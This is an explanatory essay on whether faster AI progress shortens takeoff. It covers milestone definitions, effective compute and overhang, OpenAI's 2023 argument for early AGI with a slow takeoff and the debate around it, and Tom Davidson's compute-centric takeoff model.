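# Does faster AI progress shorten takeoff?

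## What takeoff is and what it would mean to shorten it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability while research or economic growth speeds up sharply. Its length is the calendar time between two stated milestones, so a fast takeoff is a short one. The first milestone is usually AI that notably speeds up research or the economy, and the second is AI at or far above human level. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean the time from today until AI reaches a stated level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

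The length of the wait before takeoff doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. AI might take forty years to reach human level and then far surpass it within a month, or reach it in three years and take another twenty to far surpass it. A forecaster may also have good tools for estimating one quantity and poor tools for the other. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presented *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as a model of timelines only. The model has no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and METR warned that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model implies.

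The "slow" in "slow takeoff" describes how gradually AI capabilities climb and leaves the date of arrival open. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* of having long taken the term to mean a later arrival. The reverse may be closer to the truth, because in a gradual takeoff early AI systems already help to build later ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this by comparing the curves of a gradual and a sudden takeoff, where the gradual curve is higher at every date.

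The length of takeoff depends on inputs and rates, so people who disagree about whether faster AI progress is good can still agree on how long takeoff would last. They would also need premises about what people would do with the extra time to judge whether a longer takeoff is better or worse.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), started the clock at human-level machine intelligence and stopped it at superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By that scale a three-year takeoff is moderate. Bostrom also gave a formula for the pace, which the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

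rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Money and staff can increase optimization power, while recalcitrance depends largely on the technology. Much of the confusion over "faster progress" comes from mixing up the two.

Bostrom's milestones are hard to pin down. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, observed in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of "AGI" in mind. A milder starting point comes earlier, so these forecasters also report a longer takeoff, even if the course of events is the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation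 RAND, also attribute some of the disagreement over AGI dates to differing definitions, though much of it remains when the definitions match.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used world output instead of either milestone. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) popularized a definition in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, the economy therefore goes through a stage of very fast growth before it reaches extreme growth. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restated the test in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output now doubles in 24 years and the next doublings take 8 years, 2 years and 1 year, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow.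 In the historical data he used, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2.

A ratio measures how abruptly growth steepens and has no start or end date, so the ratios would be the same if the whole sequence of doublings came ten years sooner. Another problem is that signs in economic output may appear long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities, as Davidson concedes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works on the AI Futures Project, had criticized the measure on similar grounds in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

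Davidson prefers to measure takeoff in calendar time. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), the summary of his findings, he measures the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. He weights each task by the share of pay that people earned by doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the switch at a profit within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the workers who do those tasks.

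Even with such a careful definition, the estimated length of takeoff depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson gave about even odds that takeoff lasts under three years when he counted tasks across the whole economy, but only about 30% when he counted just the tasks in AI research and development. He expects AI research to be automated ahead of the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress would be fast from the start of the economy-wide takeoff.

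More recent work uses milestones inside the AI industry. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has one for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff measured between those two milestones covers a different period from Davidson's, so the lengths can't be compared without some conversion.

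Davidson also separates capability takeoff, how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, how fast its effect on the economy or the world grows. Regulation and caution could keep very capable systems out of use for decades, which would delay their impact. But if adoption delays shrink as systems improve, a gradual rise in capability could produce a sudden rise in impact. His 20%-to-100% measure concerns capability, since it counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it.

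### Effective compute and overhang

To turn milestones into years, Davidson needs a quantity that grows steadily enough to extrapolate. He uses effective compute: the computing power that goes into training a system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute has doubled without a single extra chip. For a training run it is the product of three factors:

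effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetical operation, and Davidson measures the efficiency of algorithms against those of 2020. If each milestone needs a certain amount of effective compute, the length of takeoff follows from a division:

takeoff length = gap between the milestones / growth rate of effective compute

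In Davidson's worked example, a weaker AI needs 10^30 FLOP and AGI needs 10^36, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Spending grows at 30% a year, computation per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Because these are continuous rates, they add up to 110% a year, or roughly half an order of magnitude, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

Takeoff time is the gap divided by the growth rate while AI is crossing it, so only a narrower gap or faster growth during that period can shorten takeoff. Growth before the first milestone can affect takeoff only indirectly, mainly through overhang.

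An overhang is an existing resource that nobody yet uses for AI but that developers could start using quickly. Examples include chips doing other work, money that investors could commit, and known algorithmic tricks that no one has exploited. Davidson points out that much recent progress has come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to training AI, and that this share cannot rise forever. Quickly moving the remaining chips to AI is central to the shortest takeoffs he considers, those of under a year. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion similarly observed that the hardware and content overhangs in Bostrom's argument are one-off events and may already be used up.

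If developers use an overhang during takeoff, it speeds up growth and makes takeoff shorter. If they use it beforehand, takeoff starts sooner, with less of the overhang left to speed it up. An overhang can also grow. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz give the example of a ban on large training runs, which would let chips accumulate for whoever trains next.

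### A toy example

Suppose the two milestones are 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute apart, which is also Davidson's best guess. If effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts 4 years. If AI today is 4 orders of magnitude short of the first milestone, takeoff starts in year 4 and ends in year 8.

| What changes | Growth before takeoff (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth during takeoff | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Takeoff length |
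|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Growth doubles before takeoff only | 2 | 1 | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Growth doubles throughout | 2 | 2 | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Developers use up inputs early | 2 | 0.8 | Year 2 | Year 7 | 5 years |

Doubling growth only before takeoff makes takeoff start and end two years earlier without changing its length, while doubling growth both before and during takeoff halves its length. A lasting improvement in how people do algorithmic research might speed up growth in both periods, since a better method would still help after takeoff begins.

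The last row assumes that rising spending at first adds 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, while better chips and algorithms add 0.8. Investors then hurry, and for two years spending alone adds 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, until it has risen about 250-fold and there is no more money to raise. Takeoff starts in year 2 instead of year 4. From then on, only better chips and algorithms add to effective compute, so crossing the gap takes 5 years instead of 4. Takeoff still ends a year sooner than it would have without the hurry, because the hurried world has more effective compute at every date.

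All three interventions count as "faster AI progress", but the first leaves the length of takeoff unchanged, the second shortens it, and the third lengthens it. So anyone who claims that faster AI progress shortens or lengthens takeoff has to say which input is growing faster, and for how long.

The end date is earlier in every row below the first, so it is a poor guide to length. Maximum takeoff speed, the fastest rate of capability gain during takeoff, also differs from length. If growth during takeoff runs at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for four years and then at 2 for one year, AI crosses the same gap of 4 orders of magnitude in five years. That is a year longer than in the first row, but growth in the final year is twice as fast as at any point in that row. A government that needs years to pass a law might care most about length, while the fast final year could matter more to a safety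 team that has to test each new system before the next one arrives.

The toy model's crudest assumption is that growth is constant. AI that does research speeds up growth as takeoff proceeds, and the gap may be anywhere from small to enormous.

### Early worlds and hurried worlds

"Does earlier AGI mean a shorter takeoff?" can be a question about correlation, asking whether scenarios with early AGI tend to have short takeoffs. Many forecasters think they do. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note, says that takeoff is probably slower if AGI arrives later. It gives two reasons. The first is that if each step of improvement is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, this both delays AGI and slows progress after it. The second is that AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip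 factories, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated first.

Davidson reaches a similar correlation by considering the gap between the 20% milestone and AGI. His median guess was that AGI would need 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24. The gap therefore could not exceed about 12 orders of magnitude. If he had put the requirement at 10^31, the maximum would have been about 7. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, so takeoff tends to be shorter as well as earlier.

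The correlation reverses when Davidson compares only worlds in which AGI is equally difficult. A wider gap then means that useful, weaker AI appears earlier and helps with the research for longer, so the worlds with slow takeoffs get AGI sooner.

None of this settles whether speeding up AI in the actual world would shorten its takeoff. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year in two worlds. In the easy world, the first milestone is 2 orders of magnitude away and AGI is another 2 beyond it, so AGI arrives in year 4 after a two-year takeoff. In the hard world, both distances are 6, so AGI arrives in year 12 after a six-year takeoff. The world with earlier AGI also has the shorter takeoff. But if growth in the hard world doubles only until the first milestone, AGI arrives in year 9 and takeoff still lasts six years. An early AGI date is evidence of being in an easy world,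 but faster growth doesn't reduce the orders of magnitude that a hard world requires.

One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance dominates and effort matters little. That may be true of the gap, but the growth rate across it also depends on how much money, how many chips and how many unexploited ideas are still in reserve when takeoff begins, all of which companies and governments can change.

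## OpenAI's 2023 claim that reaching AGI sooner makes takeoff slower

The best-known argument that reaching AGI sooner would make takeoff slower comes from OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He wrote in a footnote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was early AGI with a slow takeoff. Early AGI seemed to them easier to coordinate around and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, "due to less of a compute overhang" (compute means computing power). The essay gives no further argument for the link between early AGI and slow takeoff.

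Takeoff, as Altman uses the term, runs from the first AGI to its more powerful successors, with no stated end point. Davidson also counts the earlier years, when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks but far from all of them. Altman didn't say whether money, chips or algorithms would bring AGI forward, and his argument is much stronger for algorithms than for chips.

Altman claims that takeoff would be slower after an early AGI than after a late one. In the main text of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he also expects the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it starts slowly, so a quick takeoff after an early AGI wouldn't refute his claim. The claim would be false if the same technology would have taken off no faster had it arrived later.

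### Hardware that waits for software

The idea behind the footnote dates back to at least 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg published *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They began with a forecast by several AI researchers that computers would match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and that software for human-level AI would follow within about two more, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. They then asked how AI would develop after that point if the software turned out to be the harder part.

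Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk in which the two presented their argument, assumes that more hardware makes a finished AI more effective. The AI can run faster, think more intelligently or exist in more copies. Suppose first that hardware is the last obstacle. Researchers then build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer, so they have little computing power left for more copies. AI improves from there at about the pace of Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double roughly every two years.

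If software is the last obstacle, computers go on improving for years after they are powerful enough for human-level AI, while researchers search for the missing algorithm. When someone finds it, the hardware can immediately run many copies of the AI, or one much faster copy. Sandberg concluded that people should expect a gradual start if they think the software will come soon, and a sudden one if they think it will come late. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

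As evidence that software might lag, he noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Some research has to happen in sequence, because an experiment must finish before anyone can build on its result. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten.

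Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, warned that the hardware overhang grows with every year the algorithm remains unsolved, and that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes his warning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later gave hardware overhang as one reason a human-level system might improve quickly with little further effort.

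The World Wide Web followed the same pattern. The essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the Web's sudden spread in the 1990s to equipment that was already in place. Offices and homes had computers, many with modems that used the existing telephone network. If someone had released the Web in 1975, it would have spread only as computers and modems did.

Sandberg saw two ways to avoid a late, sharp takeoff through AI software: remove the obstacles to better software now, or deliberately slow the improvement of hardware. He thought the first would be very hard and doubted that anyone would want the second. Either would mean fewer chips were available when the software arrived, but only the first would make AGI come sooner. His argument doesn't support speeding up every input, because that would speed up hardware too.

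Developers improve AI software partly by training larger neural networks on more chips, so AGI may have to wait for enough hardware to do a sufficiently large training run. Even then, developers could run many copies of it, because training a network takes far more computation than running it. If 100,000 chips train the first AGI and each copy needs 10 chips to run, the same chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. Engineers also usually find ways to run a new program on less hardware, which raises the number further. Some overhang is therefore likely whenever AGI arrives, though its size is debatable.

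### Idle chips and cautious developers

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* supplies the steps that Altman's footnote left out. Hadshar and Lintz wrote it as a charitable reconstruction without speaking to OpenAI's leaders, and neither was fully convinced by it. They concede that late AGI with a slow takeoff would be better than early AGI with a slow takeoff. Their argument for hurrying depends on the claim that a slow takeoff is less likely if AGI comes late, for which they give two reasons.

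The first is coordination. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most accepted that AI was risky and supported safety work. Training a leading model took so many chips that everyone could tell who was doing it. Companies in that position might agree to move slowly through takeoff. Later the number of leading developers could rise as profits attracted newcomers, costs fell or employees left to found rivals. Agreement between Western and Chinese companies would also be harder to reach.

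The second cause is that fewer chips might be available for a sudden expansion now than later. A new computing technology or a rush of investment could abruptly increase supply. Since chips that developers already use can't give takeoff a sudden push, Hadshar and Lintz infer that a leading company might do well to use up the whole overhang, even though AGI would then come sooner. The trade looks best to them if it brings AGI forward only moderately or lengthens takeoff a great deal. (They also need the premise that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, which is a separate matter from length.)

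Altman had offered coordination as a reason why early AGI would be safer, and tied only the overhang to the speed of takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz treat both as causes of a slow takeoff, but the two can conflict. Coordination lengthens takeoff because people choose to go slowly, however many chips there are, while a smaller overhang lengthens it even if nobody chooses to. A race between companies would reduce the overhang by putting idle chips to work, but it would also make an agreement to slow down less likely. Hadshar and Lintz acknowledge the effect on the overhang, noting that it might not be larger later if racing intensifies.

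In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, one reader gave a concrete example of the complaint about racing. The reader agreed that early AGI might well help coordination, but only if companies are trying to coordinate, and said that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making the race worse. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up the field, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of reaching AGI as early as possible.

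Chips may also be easier to restrain than Hadshar and Lintz assume. One of their readers objected that they treat hardware progress as fixed, although chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A few firms or governments in that chain could slow everyone down. If they did, AGI could come later without the stock of chips growing in the meantime, which is Sandberg's second option.

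### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

Some of Altman's readers disagreed, thinking that reaching AGI sooner would leave a larger overhang. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the computing power they used, so a large overhang would remain if AGI came very soon. Another commenter replied that Altman probably meant that after a ten-year delay, computers would have improved so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

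The first commenter was talking about room to scale up, or how much larger the biggest training run could become if investors paid for it. The second was talking about how many chips exist on which a finished AGI could run, do research and improve itself. If AGI arrives early, there can be more room to scale up training but fewer chips for the AGI to run on.

Suppose a company could raise at most $100 billion for a training run. In the early case, it reaches AGI with a run costing $1 billion, and the world's AI chips can run a million copies of the AGI. In the late cases, companies already spend the full $100 billion on a run, and the world's AI chips have a thousand times more computing power in total. The number of copies those chips can run depends on why AGI was late.

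| When AGI arrives, and why | Possible increase in spending on training | Copies of AGI the world's chips can run |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 100-fold | 1 million |
| Late, because the right algorithm was hard to find | None | 1 billion |
| Late, because each copy needs 1,000 times more computing power | None | 1 million |

In the second row, a surplus of chips has built up before the algorithm is found, as in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, and takeoff could be very fast. In the third row, there is no such surplus. AGI there has no more copies than the early AGI and no room to raise spending, so its takeoff could well be the slowest of the three. Late AGI is therefore dangerous in Altman's sense only if the delay comes from software. A trend in which each larger training run yields a somewhat better model fits the third row better than the second.

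*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal*, a LessWrong post defending the company's view, gives the most vivid case for the second row. In its example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appears in 2032 instead. With the chips of the 2030s already installed, developers might have gone from that paper to a "GPT-8" in about three years. In reality, they had to wait for better chips and more money between generations. The example is persuasive if something as important as the transformer is still missing. As the first commenter on LessWrong noted, many people doubt that algorithmic progress will come in jumps like that.

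Whether early or late AGI has the shorter takeoff also depends on what AI needs to improve beyond AGI. If it needs ever larger training runs, companies that can still raise more money can move fastest, so early AGI could have the shorter takeoff. If it mainly needs a lot of research, the number of AI copies matters more, so the late AGI in the second row could have the shorter takeoff.

### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

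In early 2024 Altman was seeking investors for an expansion of chip manufacturing, at a reported cost of up to $7 trillion. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, contrasted the plan with the footnote from a year earlier. Altman had favoured early AGI because fewer chips would be available when it arrived, but now he wanted the world to make far more of them. A commenter on LessWrong took this as a sign that the overhang argument had been a rationalization. The commenter may be right about Altman's motives, but the argument could still be sound, and if it is, it counts against the chip plan.

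Defenders of the plan said that a slow takeoff starts earlier than a fast one, so anything that speeds up AI pushes towards a slow takeoff. This is true if the end date is fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2047 either way, a takeoff that starts in 2040 lasts seven years and one that starts in 2045 lasts two. But more chips can also bring the end forward. If takeoff would have run from 2030 to 2036, and new factories move the start to 2029 and the end to 2033, it starts earlier but lasts four years instead of six. Factories take years to build, so a plan made in 2024 could easily bring the end of takeoff forward by more than the start.

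Critics also offered two thought experiments. If all the technical progress of the next century happened overnight, takeoff would last a day, so speeding everything up can't always make takeoff slower. If instead everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then resumed work where they had stopped, takeoff would come twenty years later and last just as long. To slow takeoff by reaching AGI sooner, developers must speed up everything except the input that limits progress during takeoff. Many people who expect AGI to come from today's methods think this input is chips. On their view, a crash programme to build chip factories is one of the worst ways to reach AGI sooner if the goal is a slower takeoff.

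The defenders' better argument was that companies use each new AI chip immediately, so developers learn from every increase in scale. Many of these chips are also specialized for current networks and might run a very different kind of AI badly. The defenders asked critics to compare this with a world in which investors ignored AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two and a half years. Computing would become 256 times cheaper, and hardware worth $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion. Someone would eventually try a large neural network on it, with sudden results.

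That is a good argument against neglecting AI for twenty years. It applies much less to the chip plan, since the alternative was for OpenAI to keep developing AI with fewer new chips. Specialization helps only if takeoff depends on a new kind of algorithm that the chips can't run. A bigger industry would also have more capacity to make other designs, including flexible ones. One defender extended the overhang argument to everything, counting even unbuilt chip factories as an overhang, but later conceded that this might have gone too far.

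Altman has also given a commercial reason for the expansion. In a 2025 blog post about a vast programme of chips, power and data centres, he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". A company with that incentive will build chips whether or not doing so lengthens takeoff.

### Chips and developers since 2023

Events since the essay have supported one part of Altman's argument and weakened another. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the resources AI companies could draw on before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, that could be redesigned for AI. Vast amounts of text were ready for training, and most office work already took place on computers. AI companies have used all of this quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, the world's AI computing capacity was about a thousand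 times its level at the start of 2022.

Few AI chips are now idle. Demand has grown faster than supply, some AI companies have tightened their usage limits, and rental prices for four-year-old chips have risen after a long decline. If an overhang means unused chips, early progress has reduced it, much as Hadshar and Lintz hoped.

But the total stock of chips matters more than the idle part. A company that has just built AGI can take chips from its customers and use them to run AI researchers. It would lose revenue, but it wouldn't have to wait for new chips to be made. The potential overhang, measured by the hardware on which a new AGI could run, has grown enormously since Altman wrote, unless the computing power each copy needs has grown just as much.

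This growth also contradicts an assumption in Tallinn's older argument, that hardware would improve at the pace of Moore's law regardless of progress in AI. On that assumption, finishing the software sooner meant finishing it with fewer chips. Since 2022, though, progress in AI has been the main reason to make AI chips. With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would have taken about twenty years, but the industry managed it in little more than four. Part of that increase came from moving factories from other products to AI, so the total supply of computing power rose by less. Even so, the progress that brought AGI closer also sped up chip production, so early AGI would not necessarily arrive when chips are scarce.

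The supply of chips can't keep growing at this rate for long. The essay puts the current doubling time of AI computing capacity at seven months. A thousandfold rise since early 2022 implies an average doubling time closer to five months, so growth may already have slowed. The essay reports the conventional view that by 2030 AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip production, and capacity will then grow no faster than the industry can build new factories. Memory chips may run short sooner. One analyst cited in the essay expects AI to use most of the world's memory chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

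Chip supply would grow faster during a takeoff that starts before those limits bind than during a later one. The toy example in the previous section had a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. If better algorithms add half an order of magnitude a year and chip capacity doubles every seven months, adding about another half, crossing the gap takes roughly four years. If chip capacity instead doubles every two years, it adds only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and crossing takes about six years. On these assumptions, early AGI has the shorter takeoff because the industry still has room to expand during takeoff. Altman's conclusion holds only if the larger stock of chips available to a later takeoff outweighs the slower growth in supply.

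The evidence on coordination is mixed too. The number of leading developers hasn't grown the way Hadshar and Lintz feared. A leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and the essay counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, with Chinese developers roughly eight months behind. But it also says everyone in the industry feels they are racing.

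Leaders of AI companies began to speak more openly of restraint as AI took on more of their companies' research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development and postponed the start of his company's next large training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

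These delays are short compared with a takeoff of several years. If a new generation of models took three months to develop, a 14-day wait each time would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, or less if other work continued during the wait. The delays show that a leading company will accept some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is still unknown whether several companies will accept a long delay during takeoff, when each would have the most to gain by going ahead.

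### Altman's "faster takeoff"

Altman's forecast has changed since 2023. In February 2026, at Express Adda, a public interview in New Delhi, he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought" (about 39 minutes into the recording). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that the AI OpenAI was using internally had sped up the company's development so much that he thought AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence not far off.

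Compared with the 2023 footnote, this looks like a failed prediction, since AGI seemed nearer and takeoff faster at the same time. The footnote could still be right, because takeoff might have been even faster if AGI had arrived in 2036. But this is evidence against relying on early AGI to make takeoff slow. Altman attributed the faster takeoff to AI speeding up AI research. The overhang argument is about the chips available when AGI arrives, and it doesn't estimate how large that speedup will be. Fortune reported that by September OpenAI was claiming its agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

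In August 2026 Altman told a podcast, "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," as Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* reported. He had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software businesses soon after its release in 2023, and had underestimated how long people go on buying from the same companies and using the same tools. These remarks were about the economy, while his New Delhi remarks were about research inside AI companies, so they are compatible if capability takeoff is running ahead of his expectations and impact takeoff behind them. Slow adoption by customers may give society more time to adapt, but it doesn't slow a company that uses its best models for its own research.

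## Davidson's compute-based model of takeoff

Altman put no numbers on his argument about overhang, so readers couldn't tell how large the effect might be. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) calculates how long takeoff lasts, on his 20%-to-100% measure, using numbers for money, chips, algorithms and the help that AI gives to research.

The model also quantifies two findings mentioned earlier. Easier AGI goes with a shorter takeoff, but if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a shorter takeoff goes with later AGI.

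### How far AI has to go

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP. He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain and trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train an AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her median was 10^35 FLOP, which Davidson multiplied by ten in his *Takeoff speeds report* because he thought AGI would be harder. He assumes that better algorithms simply lower the requirement, which leaves out the possibility that AGI needs a different kind of AI. The AI Futures Project judged in 2025 that AI benchmark scores had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain.

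Davidson calls the difference in effective compute between the 20% milestone and AGI the "effective FLOP gap." His best guess is that this gap is 4 orders of magnitude, which means the weaker AI would take 10^32 FLOP.

Davidson's evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of his model. He guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them, which makes the gap about 5 orders of magnitude. Extrapolations of language models' test scores suggest that mastering the last benchmark would take about 4 orders of magnitude more training compute than mastering the first. Paid work is more varied than benchmarks, so the true gap could be wider.

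Human brains suggest a narrower compute gap between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Among humans, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. If AI improved with size in the same way, a model ten times larger would gain roughly 120 points, which might be enough to cross the gap. Training it would take about 100 times the computation, or 2 orders of magnitude more, because larger models also need more data. The extrapolation is enormous, and it treats intelligence as a single scale. Davidson notes that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators can. Machines may take over some tasks long before others, and comparisons between people or between species don't show this.

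He also thinks automating part of a job is harder than it looks. Employers organize work around a person who does the whole job and knows its context. If they can't reorganize it within a year, AI may be of little use to them until it can do nearly everything. This would narrow the gap, because "20% of tasks" includes only those that organizations could readily hand over.

Davidson wouldn't have been surprised by a gap of anywhere from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last from 2 to 16 years across that range.

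### Investment and research

To find out how fast AI crosses the gap, Davidson adds up three growth rates:

g(effective compute) = g(money spent on training) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

g is the continuous growth rate for the largest training run. All three rates depend on investment, which he expects to jump when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. He calls this "wake-up", because investors and governments then recognize how much money AI could make. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on hardware research grows at about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% after it. Spending on software research grows at about 20% before and 25% after. The world's spending on computing power grows at 22% a year, and the largest training run's share of it grows at about 75% a year until it reaches a cap.

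Davidson thought a single training run could realistically use about 10% of the world's computing power over a year. In 2022, developers could have made the largest known run 1,000 to 10,000 times larger with existing chips before reaching that limit. He expected them to use up much of that room, so that by 2030 they could make the largest run only 10 to 100 times larger.

Money for research works more slowly. Davidson uses a standard model from growth economics in which discoveries become harder to find:

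g(output) = r × g(cumulative research input)

The output is either FLOP per dollar or algorithmic efficiency. Each time the total research done to date doubles, the output doubles r times. Economists usually write r as 1 / (1 − φ), where a lower φ (phi) means past discoveries make new ones harder to find.

For hardware, Davidson compared 28% annual growth in the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips with 5.4% annual growth in cumulative research spending, and got an r of 5.2. For software, he used an OpenAI finding that the computation needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved every 16 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew by 52% a year. Research input had grown by about 20% a year, so r was roughly 2.5. He halved it to 1.25 because progress on image recognition is easy to measure and researchers might improve the algorithms for AGI more slowly. With these values,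 each doubling of hardware performance takes about 14% more research than the one before, while each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 74% more.

Because r applies to cumulative research, a sudden rise in annual spending takes years to have its full effect. If annual spending on hardware research went from growing 5% a year to growing 17% a year, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10% a year. Buying more chips for a training run benefits that run, but much of the benefit from a sudden expansion of chip research could arrive after takeoff is over. Doubling the number of researchers also produces less than twice the progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

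Davidson first worked out how long takeoff would last if people did all the research. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run had reached its maximum share of chips. Crossing 4 orders of magnitude would take around 8 years. A simulation that modeled investment in more detail and included additional bottlenecks gave 12 years.

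### When AI does part of the research

At present the input to software research is the work of human researchers. Once AI can do all the research, the input is the effective compute that developers spend on running AI researchers. The *Takeoff speeds report* writes these two cases as:

I = L (people do all the research)

I = C (AI does all the research)

I is the annual research input, L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute for AI researchers. In the second case, better algorithms increase C, so they also increase the input to further research.

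Between these cases, Davidson divides research into many tasks and lets AI take them over gradually. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks, the summary from Open Philanthropy gives these limits for the boost to research input:

minimum boost = 1 / (1 − x)

maximum boost = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The minimum speedup comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and research input doubles. The maximum applies if developers also run an unlimited number of AIs on the automated tasks. This maximum depends on ρ (rho), which measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the maximum the cube of the minimum. Automating half the tasks then speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating 20% by a factor of 1.25 to 2.

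The boost weakens over time because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Physical resources also limit progress. Davidson's "wild guess" was that even unlimited AGI would speed up hardware research only about 100-fold if laboratories got no more equipment. In software research, the limit would be the computers available for running experiments.

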